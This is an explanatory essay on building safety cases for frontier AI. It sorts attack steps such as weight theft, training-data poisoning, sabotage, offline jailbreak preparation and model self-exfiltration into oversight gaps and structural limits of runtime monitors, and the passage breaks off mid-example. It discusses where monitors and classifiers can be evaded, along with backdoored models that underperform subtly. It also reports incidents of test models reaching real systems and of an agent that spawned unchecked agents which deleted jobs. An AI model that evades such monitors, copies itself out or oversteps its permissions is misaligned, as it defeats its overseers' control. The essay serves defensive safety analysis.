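# Representing risks that no deployment-time safeguard can address in AI safety arguments

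## Safety cases and the controls that act while a model runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades, and researchers and AI companies are now working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these arguments rely on runtime controls, also called deployment-time safeguards. These are filters, permission checks and monitors that act on a model's inputs, outputs or actions while its operator runs it. Runtime controls can't prevent some harms, because a thief who copies a model can run it elsewhere, and a saboteur can tamper with it before the controls are active. To make a safety case complete, a developer has to include such risks in the argument separately and use other evidence to show that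 they are addressed.

### The parts of a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain in 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor site. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and each operator had to show how it met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

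Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for an imaginary AI model:

- **Objective.** The yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.
- **Argument.** The model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. The developer splits this claim into several dangerous capabilities and argues that the model falls short of a red line on each.
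- **Evidence.** Test results, reports from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to attack the system), and a record of how experts chose the red lines.
- **Scope.** Anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, plus some further training. Past that point the developer must write a new case.

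The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for it even for near-term systems. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Normally the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides.

How well safety cases work is less certain than their long history suggests. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted them because the idea looked sensible, without conclusive evidence of their value. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. This can easily happen with scope, since a reviewer can check every claim in a document without asking what it leaves out. There is also little finished work to check for frontier AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component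 of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models that customers could build on.

### The main kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments for AI systems by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe.

In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. A red team lists plans that a user, or the model itself, could follow to cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs substitute tasks that anyone following those plans would have to master, and trains the model on them specifically. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the plans either.

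In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm without safeguards, and relies on the safeguards to prevent it. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will pursue their best available strategy for causing it, and the red team tests whether any strategy gets past the safeguards.

A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not attempt it. The evidence is consistent good behaviour across many tests, together with reasons to expect the same behaviour after deployment. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument, deference, in which people rely on the judgment of AI advisers they have already found credible.

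If someone takes the model and runs it on another computer, the inability argument still holds fairly well, because the tests already assumed an unrestricted model. The control argument fails immediately, because the safeguards do not move with the model. The trustworthiness argument falls in between, because good behaviour comes from training, and whoever holds the model can retrain it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in its survey of safeguards that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo safety training.

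Inability arguments are running out. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could write that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. By September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI could no longer argue inability for that risk, so it justified release by pointing to safeguards and the model's improved behaviour.

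Control arguments also hold only up to some level of model capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that, for models that manipulate people, the developer has to assume the red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's own. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the model is about as capable as a human expert. For now, safety cases still rely heavily on runtime controls.

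### One request through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its operator's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Either a security engineer or an attacker might ask a hosted coding agent to check a company's web server for weaknesses and repair them.

The operator's first controls apply to the account. The Frontier Model Forum describes identity checks and tiers of access, and OpenAI makes its model refuse a wider range of risky requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. An input classifier, which may be a separate small model or another copy of the main one with special instructions, then scores the request for signs of harm. A high score can block the request or divert it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such diversion, in which the system switches to a less capable model after certain biology questions.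 The filters had been flagging too many harmless questions, and an update cut the diversions by about 85%.

While the model computes its answer, the operator can run a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers of the computation). Probes take little compute, and they sometimes detect a problem when the text looks harmless.

When the agent tries to run a command on the server, permission checks determine whether it may. The operator can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, or require a person to approve each piece of code. OpenAI also runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions, and these stop activity that looks unauthorised. In OpenAI's own apps, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while for API customers the task stops.

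An output classifier scores the model's reply. Some systems do this while the model is still writing, so that the operator can stop the reply partway. Operators later search their logs for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces, and human reviewers judge the ambiguous cases. If they find abuse, the operator can act against the user. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a reprint of an OpenAI post, lists disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and watching for new ones.

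Trained refusal, where the model itself declines to help, differs from classifiers and offline detection because it comes from the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusal, which lasts until someone trains it away. OpenAI lists all three as layers of a single defence, and refusal has become a stronger layer. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model past its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

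The classifiers, permission checks and logs are software around the weights. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Someone who held the weights would have the model without any of these safeguards.

### From data collection to retirement

A request takes seconds or hours. The model that answers it has a much longer history, and runtime controls cover only part of it.

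| Stage | What the developer does | Runtime controls | Risks that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers text, code and example answers | None | Poisoned training data |
| Training | Adjusts the weights to fit the data, then has the model practise tasks | Partial: sandboxes and monitors on practice runs | Poisoned training data, sabotage, weight theft |
| Testing | Measures what the model can do and how it behaves | Partial, sometimes off on purpose | Sabotage, weight theft |
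| Internal deployment | Uses the model for its own work | Varies by developer | Sabotage, weight theft |
| Release | Serves the model to outside users | The full set | Weight theft, attacks developed offline |
| Retirement | Ends the service | None, since nothing is running | Theft of stored weights |

The table simplifies its middle rows, training and testing. A model in training already acts, at least during practice tasks, so some of the same tools apply. A 2026 risk document from Anthropic lists monitoring and sandboxing during both training and evaluation. In testing, the developer often needs to turn the safeguards off to learn what the model can do without them. This adds risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems. An outside company's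 test environment had been misconfigured and left open to the internet.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, usually comes before release. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 went first to Anthropic's own staff, for work that included model training and security. Companies differ considerably in how they control internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of everything the model does internally and an alignment test it must pass before any internal use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is looser about the misuse of dangerous capabilities, requiring adequate deployment safeguards for external deployment but not for internal deployment or further development. For models that could automate AI research, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal use.

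Safeguards can miss some traffic even after a model is released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing a later Anthropic risk report, that the lapse lasted eleven months. The filters existed, but nobody had applied them to that traffic. This is an oversight gap, a step towards harm that the present controls miss but a feasible runtime control could detect and stop. A structural limit, by contrast, is a step towards harm that no runtime control within the system's stated boundary could detect and stop, however good it became.

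Four risks in the table involve steps that look like structural limits:

- **Theft of model weights.** Someone copies the weights and runs the model on other machines, where the developer's controls do not exist.
- **Poisoned training data.** Someone plants material in the training data so that the finished model has a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.
- **Sabotage before deployment.** An employee, an intruder or another AI model tampers with the code, the training or the safety tests before the model reaches its users.
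- **Attacks developed offline.** An attacker does the preparation on computers the developer does not operate, so that the runtime controls meet at most the finished attack.

### A sound argument with a hole in it

AI companies know that classifiers do not protect a model's weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that each policy makes separate commitments to protect the weights and to apply safeguards on deployment. The difficulty is in combining the two in one safety argument.

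Clymer and colleagues place the security of the weights among the "deployment assumptions", which the developer justifies before turning to how the AI systems behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts it inside the control argument, where one example claim is that nobody will steal the weights. Either arrangement works if the developer then produces evidence, but both make it easy to state the claim without support and move on to the classifiers, for which measurements exist.

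Much of the safety case literature tends to focus on deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, whereas in aviation or nuclear power the case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, but the version they work through covers a "deployment window", the period in which the system operates, which begins after data collection and training are over.

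Developers also narrow the claim. In a separate risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of *autonomous* actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This claim is legitimate and clearly scoped, and it would still be true if a criminal stole the weights and used them.

Suppose a developer argues that runtime controls keep the risk from its hosted service below the threshold if the weights stay secure and the training was clean. The argument for this conditional claim can be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and the evidence for the controls can be excellent, even if the company guards its weights badly. If the company improves its classifiers so that half as many harmful requests get through, the risk from the hosted service falls, but the chance that someone copies the weights does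 not change.

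## How to tell an oversight gap from a structural limit

Runtime controls clearly cannot address stolen weights, but other cases are harder to classify. A model might copy its own weights by running commands that a monitor can see, and a poisoned model might send its harmful answer directly to the output filter. The main ideas for classifying such cases come from computer security research in the 1970s on how people who did not trust each other could share one computer.

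### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, which was no help against a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, a guard checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The guard has to meet three requirements:

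- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed on all three counts with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the guard itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people had already broken into it in several exercises.

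In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call the rule against exceptions "complete mediation" and point out that it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation.

The runtime controls around a hosted model are guards of this kind, though less dependable ones. A classifier is usually a neural network, and nobody can test one completely. Its size is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it does not make any attack step impossible for the classifier to catch. An attack step is one action on the way to a harm, such as copying a file or sending a prompt. Structural limits arise when a step never passes through the guard, or when someone has altered the guard or the model before either runs.

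Safeguards on a hosted service cannot stop theft or offline preparation, because someone who copies weights from a storage server, or practises an attack on a computer at home, sends nothing through the service. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the underlying difficulty as "putting strings on information". A person who gives income records to a tax adviser would like to stop the adviser from passing them on to a mailing-list company, but the computer that released the records cannot control how they are used afterwards. Systems that attempted this were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder mention contracts and barbed wire fences as partial protections outside the computer.

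Poisoning and sabotage take effect before a deployment-time safeguard starts running. Anderson worried about trap doors, hidden openings that someone leaves in the operating system so that a user can later suspend the security controls. Attacking the system could not rule them out, because a team can miss a trap door that exists. The panel's remedies all applied before the system ran. Everyone who built or maintained the critical parts would need a security clearance, and someone would have to certify the compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) or check their output independently.

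An AI developer has to consider sabotage of the classifier separately from sabotage of the model. If a saboteur has weakened the classifier, harmful requests get through and the logs look normal. The classifier still works if the saboteur has poisoned only the model, and it may catch what the model does later.

Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor: that the system has identified every user correctly, that other measures protect the machines, storage media and communication lines, and that the hardware works. An AI developer's classifiers depend on similar assumptions, and a safety case that omits them has the hole described in the previous section.

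### What a perfect monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that nobody can tamper with and nothing can get past cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000) worked out which rules it cannot enforce in *Enforceable Security Policies*. Schneider's monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break the rule. It has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different input.

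Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Here, σ is one run of the program, and p(σ) is the statement that the run is acceptable.

1. The rule judges each run on its own. The program obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a bad beginning. If p is false for a partial run τ, then p is false for every run that begins with τ. The program might stop at τ, so the monitor cannot wait to see whether things improve.
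3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then for some number i, p is already false for the first i steps of σ.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a *safety property*. Informally, it forbids some definite bad event. In Schneider's standard example, a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program at the next attempt to send.

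A ban on leaking secrets fails the first condition. A program's output reveals a secret if a different secret would have changed the output, and a single run does not show whether it would have. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages once the program has read the secret. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

The same distinction applies to a poisoned model. A monitor can enforce a rule about single runs, such as "The agent never sends a password to an outside address," whether or not the model has a backdoor. Checking that "the agent writes equally good code for every customer" requires comparing runs. If a backdoor makes the code slightly worse for one company, each piece looks like ordinary mediocre work. A model that deliberately underperforms on safety research raises the same problem, because detecting it requires comparing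 its work with what it could have produced.

This is not a proof about AI safeguards in general, because Schneider's class of monitors excludes tools that analyse or modify a program before it runs and anything that uses information from outside the run. For example, an operator could send the agent the same task twice, once without the customer's name, and compare the results. Schneider left open how much such extra information adds.

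A real classifier also can't do everything the theory permits, because it has to recognise the forbidden step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the rule has to cover them all. "Giving significant help with a biological weapon" is much vaguer than sending a message, which is at least a definite event, and a classifier will miss cases of it.

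### Blocking an action and only observing it

Monitors of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation is definite and shows up in finite time, but the monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program, because time continues to pass.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

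- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can block the login, so it can enforce the rule.
- The system must answer every request within three units of time. If the fourth tick of the clock comes without an answer, the system has broken the rule, and the monitor can only record it.

A monitor can prevent every violation only if each one becomes final at an action the monitor can block. If a violation becomes final at an action the monitor can only observe, the monitor detects it but cannot prevent it.

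The operator of a hosted model can block an answer until the user receives it. After that, the operator may find the exchange in a log but cannot take the answer back. Saltzer and Schroeder give the similar example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but has to damage the cabinet, and the owner will notice. Detection is still useful, because an operator who spots the exchange can close the account before the next request. In a safety case, the developer should count this detection as protection against the next attack step, not the one already taken.

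Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor at least sees every action, even those it cannot block. Weight theft is worse than any case they consider, because the developer can neither observe nor block a thief starting the stolen model on another machine.

With AI systems, operators can often observe an action but not block it only because they chose a slow monitor. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company controls its own coding agents. One of their concerns is a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how fast the agents act. They define loss of control partly by time, so that people have lost control if they can no longer halt or reverse an agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. A monitor that reads the log half an hour after an agent deletes a database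 can only detect the deletion, but the operator could block it by checking each command before it runs. The slow monitor is therefore an oversight gap, not a structural limit like the passage of time, which no operator can block.

### Four questions to ask of each attack step

A developer can turn these ideas into a test:

1. Does the step pass through a system the operator runs, as part of a model's inputs, outputs or actions?
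2. Is the information needed to recognise the step visible there in time?
3. Can the operator intervene before the step is complete?
4. If any of these answers is no, would a feasible runtime control within the system boundary change it to yes?

If the first three answers are yes and a working control is in place, runtime controls cover the step, and the developer can measure how often they fail. If the present controls miss the step but a feasible control would reach it, the step is an oversight gap. The step is a structural limit only if the answer to at least one of the first three questions is no and the answer to the fourth is also no.

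The test applies to individual steps because whole attacks usually combine different kinds of steps. In "An attacker steals the model and uses it to write malware", the attacker steals the model, sets up a new machine and requests malware. The hosted service's runtime controls do not apply to the stolen copy, so they cannot catch the request. The attack as a whole can still look partly covered, because those controls would have had a good chance of catching the same request on the hosted service.

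A structural limit applies only to runtime controls, and a developer may have other ways to prevent the step. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten protections that Anthropic applies to its weights, including a cap on outgoing network traffic and a rule that two people must approve access. These protections act on people and machines rather than on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, so they are not runtime controls, even though they operate while the company is running. They also call for a different kind of evidence.

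Most disagreements about the test will be over what counts as "feasible". An operator can stop every attack that uses its service by switching the service off. Schneider likewise notes that, in theory, a policy that forbids every run also forbids every bad one. Basin and colleagues rule out this extreme by requiring that the monitor never halt a run that obeys the rule. That standard is too strict for classifiers, because they all block some harmless requests.

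A more practical standard is that a control is feasible if the operator could build it with known methods during the period the safety case covers, and the service would still be useful with it in place. The developer should record the cost separately, because if cost counted towards the label, any gap would become a structural limit once closing it was expensive enough.

There is a published checklist for a neighbouring problem. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, asks which of a company's rules it should enforce while an AI agent is running. Koch wrote the checklist for business agents, and the worked example is a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders. There are six criteria:

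- whether someone has to prevent the harm beforehand;
- whether the relevant facts are visible before the agent acts;
- how precisely someone can write the rule;
- how much human judgment it calls for;
- how hard a mistake is to undo;
- how clearly the records show what the control did.

The rule "Only approved suppliers may receive orders" is well suited to a deployment-time check, because software can consult a list before the order goes out. "Supplier rankings should remain fair" is poorly suited to one, and Koch assigns it to design, audits and human review.

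The visibility criterion is close to the second question of the sorting test. The others mostly concern whether a runtime rule is a good idea, not whether it could reach the step. For example, a purchase that the company can easily cancel scores lower than one it cannot, because an auditor can correct it later, but a runtime check could stop either. Koch's checklist also has no criterion for whether the agent is on the company's systems, which is the first thing to ask about stolen weights. The checklist is more useful after the sorting, when a developer decides how to handle the steps that runtime controls can reach. Koch presents it as a heuristic and leaves testing on real deployments to future work.

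### Eight attack steps, sorted

The table applies the four questions to eight steps. A step is "reachable" if a feasible runtime control could detect and stop it, whether or not the operator has one.

| Attack step | Passes through a system the operator runs? | Visible in time? | Can the operator intervene? | Would a feasible runtime control help? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor asks for weapons help on a platform with the filters off | Yes | Yes, but nobody is checking | Yes | Yes, the existing filters | Oversight gap |
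| An outsider copies the weights from storage | Not through the model | No | No | No | Structural limit |
| A model copies its own weights by running commands | Yes | Yes, if a monitor checks commands first | Yes | Yes | Reachable; an oversight gap if nobody monitors the commands |
| A rival collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them | Collection yes, training no | Only across many requests | During collection | During collection | Collection reachable; training a structural limit |
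| Someone plants poisoned text in the training data | No | No | No | No | Structural limit |
| A poisoned model acts on its backdoor | Yes | Only if the behaviour is recognisable | Yes, if a monitor recognises it | Sometimes | Depends on the behaviour |
| An engineer weakens a classifier by hand before launch | No | No | No | No | Structural limit |
| An attacker perfects a jailbreak offline, then sends it | Only when sent | Only when sent | Only when sent | Only when sent | Preparation a structural limit; sending reachable |

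If an outsider steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself, the result is the same: a copy that the developer does not control. The theft is a structural limit, but the self-copying is an oversight gap because the model has to act through the developer's own systems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August document, reproduces the company's list of eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe. One is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", meaning the model copies itself out and keeps running. The commentary discusses securing the weights against outside thieves under a separate heading.

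A risk that safeguards can address is not necessarily under control. thezvi is not persuaded that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to an outside machine, and quotes the company's admission that its monitoring setup includes some simple ways to turn the monitoring off. If the model can use one of them, the monitoring is not tamper-proof, which would be an oversight gap because the operator can remove that option. Once the copy is running on someone else's machine, its later actions are structural limits, as they would be if someone had stolen the model.

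Whether a risk is an oversight gap or a structural limit depends on the route the attack takes, so the same attacker can present either. A dishonest employee who copies the weights by hand bypasses the runtime controls, but if the employee tells a company coding agent to copy them, the request and the commands pass through those controls. Likewise, if an engineer uses an AI agent to weaken a classifier, the agent's monitor has a chance to catch the change.

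Broad threat categories can hide the difference between an oversight gap and a structural limit. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups several routes together as "deployment model theft". These include distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on answers collected through the model's own interface, and an insider's access to the model files. Distillation requires a great many requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the copy measurably better at high-risk tasks. An operator can look for traffic on that scale and limit it, but this doesn't help against an insider who copies the files, because copying them sends no requests to the model.

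The poisoned model is the hardest row to classify. Planting the text is a structural limit, because no deployed model is involved yet. Once the finished model acts on its backdoor, the classification depends on what the backdoor does. An output filter can catch a leaked password but is unlikely to catch code that is slightly worse for one customer. If the operator uses another copy of the same model as its classifier, that copy has the same backdoor, so the developer should not count it as an independent check.

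Some fixable mistakes are not oversight gaps. thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of accidentally training several models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, partly because someone had misconfigured the training data filters. Anthropic could fix the filters, but they work on data before the model is finished, so they are not runtime controls. A developer who writes this up should treat the unwanted training data as a structural limit for runtime controls and offer evidence about the filters instead.

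### How the system boundary changes the label

All these answers assume a system boundary, which states the models, machines, people and stages that the safety case covers. Carlucci and colleagues place it at the edge of the developer's organisation. They add that drawing such boundaries requires interpretation, and that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw them elsewhere. They think the method should make these judgments auditable, since it cannot remove them.

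Zhang and colleagues set a narrower scope, which includes threats that arise during deployment and excludes attacks on training. Their scheme therefore does not cover tampering with a model file during training. They do expect monitoring to catch tampering in the repository from which a live application loads its updates, which they call "live model poisoning", even though the tampering could be identical in both cases.

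A developer has to distinguish a structural limit from a step that is out of scope. When a step is a structural limit, the risk stays in the safety case and the developer must provide other evidence about it. The safety case does not cover a step that is out of scope, so a reader who overlooks the scope statement may assume that someone has dealt with it.

A developer's boundary can also move. After its models got into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The partner controls the network settings in these environments, so the developer can bring those settings within its boundary only by agreement. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. These changes made visible some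 steps that nobody had been in a position to see, and they required no advance in technology.

Promises to customers can have the same effect. A harmful project may be recognisable only across many requests, and an operator that keeps no records cannot compare them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a plan to keep data from the company's most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. Without the records, the answer to the second question is "no" because of a privacy commitment, which customers may have good reasons to want but which the company can renegotiate. The safety case should state that the step is an oversight gap and that closing it would reduce customers' privacy.

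A step's label can also change from "oversight gap" to "structural limit". If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's controls, so those controls can no longer reach requests they used to reach. A label should therefore include a date as well as a boundary. Anthropic expects to issue a new risk report every three to six months, and each report would be a good time to sort the steps again.

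### Eleven months without biology filters

The lapse on contractor traffic from the previous section, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, shows how the test works on a real case. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. A flag meant only for internal use switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so no reviewer received the exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged.

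Under the sorting test, this was clearly an oversight gap, because Anthropic already had a feasible control. The traffic went through its systems, and the transcripts, which it later searched, contained the necessary information. It could have blocked a harmful answer with the classifiers it was already using for this elsewhere.

Under Anderson's rule about exceptions, if a system suspends the guard for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the guard. The flag made such an exception for contractors. With the classifiers off, the remaining protection was mostly the contractors' honesty and the screening by the vendors who hired them. Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors before April 2026.

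Another old principle helps explain why the lapse lasted so long. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access by default and grant it only on stated grounds. A mistake in such a system locks out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If a system instead allows access by default and blocks only what is forbidden, as a blocking classifier does, a mistake lets people through and nobody notices in normal use. The contractors had no reason to report that their questions were being answered.

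Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that a person had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They read only transcripts that one model had flagged, but the review is still decent evidence that the lapse did little damage. The result doesn't affect whether the lapse counts as an oversight gap, because a feasible control could have covered the traffic whether or not anyone abused it.

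More worryingly, the company's safety argument had left out the platforms entirely. Anthropic now says that its February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The company had left the contractors' traffic off the list rather than mislabelling it. The four questions can sort only the steps that someone has thought of, and Anthropic says that the discovery makes other such lapses more likely. thezvi remarks that when we hear that someone got around the classifiers, we should suspect that they literally went around them, without needing a jailbreak.

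A smaller incident was also an oversight gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It says that blocking controls it has since introduced would very likely have prevented the bypass.

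### Two ways to get the label wrong

A developer has an incentive to call an oversight gap a structural limit. If the developer reports a gap in the safety case, readers will naturally ask why nobody has closed it. A structural limit sounds like a fact about the world, so the developer can pass the risk to the security team or move it to a list of assumptions. This incentive grows with the cost of the missing control.

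A developer could mistake an oversight gap for a structural limit when describing how it monitors internal use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors read a quarter of the potentially consequential actions from its common coding agents but only 0.2% of its other internal traffic that involved tools, and the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all took place in that second group. Human reviewers look at about 50 cases a week, and no company could have people read everything. But the sampling rate of an automated monitor is largely a spending decision, so a developer who wrote "no one can monitor all internal use" would be presenting that decision as a structural limit. Anthropic instead published the rates and acknowledged gaps in its coverage, though it left the specific weaknesses out of the public version of its report.

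The same mistake is harder to notice when it comes from drawing the boundary too narrowly. A developer could include only the public service, leave out contractor platforms, and then truthfully report that no control within the boundary could have monitored the traffic. If the developer could have switched on a control at a given step, that step belongs inside the boundary and the missing control is a gap.

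The opposite error is to treat a structural limit as a gap and promise a better filter. Koch calls a badly placed runtime rule "a design failure even if it executes correctly". Suppose a developer responds to the risk of poisoned training data by adding an output classifier. The classifier may work as designed and catch some effects of the poisoning, but subtler effects still get through, and the data is as easy to poison as before. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly worried that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

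Treating a structural limit as an oversight gap is also tempting, because a new classifier comes with test scores that a developer can put in a safety case, while work on the origin of training data or staff loyalty yields fewer numbers. This error is probably more dangerous than the reverse. A developer who treats a gap as structural leaves a fix undone but still has to account for the risk. Treating a structural limit as a gap lets the developer describe the risk as temporary and wait for an upgrade that will not help. Either mistake also affects the developer's estimate of total risk.

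One remedy is to require the developer to explain each label in a sentence. For an oversight gap, the sentence names the missing control, where it would act, what it would cost, and a date for adding it. For a structural limit, it identifies which of the first three questions gets a "no" and explains why no feasible control within the boundary would change that answer. An outside auditor can dispute this explanation more easily than a bare label.

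Sometimes the developer cannot honestly write either sentence, as with the backdoor that makes code slightly worse for one customer. Sending each task twice and comparing the results might expose it, or the differences might be lost in the normal variation of the model's output. Until the developer has measured how well this comparison works, the safety case should give runtime controls no credit for that step and rely on evidence about the training data.

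## Ways to write an unreachable risk into the argument

After a developer labels an attack step a structural limit, the safety case must still account for the risk. The developer can exclude it from the scope, assume that it will not happen, give it a separate branch of the argument, or record that a named person has accepted it. The choice changes what the headline claim means, even if its wording stays the same.

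Suppose a company hosts a model called Heron and claims that "Heron is safe". The table shows what this claim would mean under each treatment of weight theft.

| Treatment | What the company writes | What "Heron is safe" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it from scope | "This case covers the hosted service only." | The hosted service is safe, and stolen copies are a separate matter |
| Assume it away | "Nobody steals the weights." | Heron is safe if nobody steals the weights |
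| Give it a branch | "The risk from theft is below a stated limit," with evidence | Heron is safe, theft included |
| Accept it | "Some risk of theft remains, and the chief executive accepts it." | Heron is safe apart from one known risk |

### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for safety engineers. The main elements are:

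- A *goal* is a claim, such as "The output filter blocks requests for weapons help."
- A *strategy* explains how several smaller goals support a larger one.
- A *solution* points to a piece of evidence, such as one section of a test report.
- A *context* element defines a term or limits the conditions under which a claim holds.
- An *assumption* is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
- An *undeveloped goal* is a claim that the author has deliberately left without an argument. A hollow diamond marks it.

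A context or an assumption applies to everything below the goal it is attached to. Here is the company's first draft, with the drawing turned into text:

```
Goal 1: Heron is safe to deploy.
|  Assumption: Nobody steals the weights.
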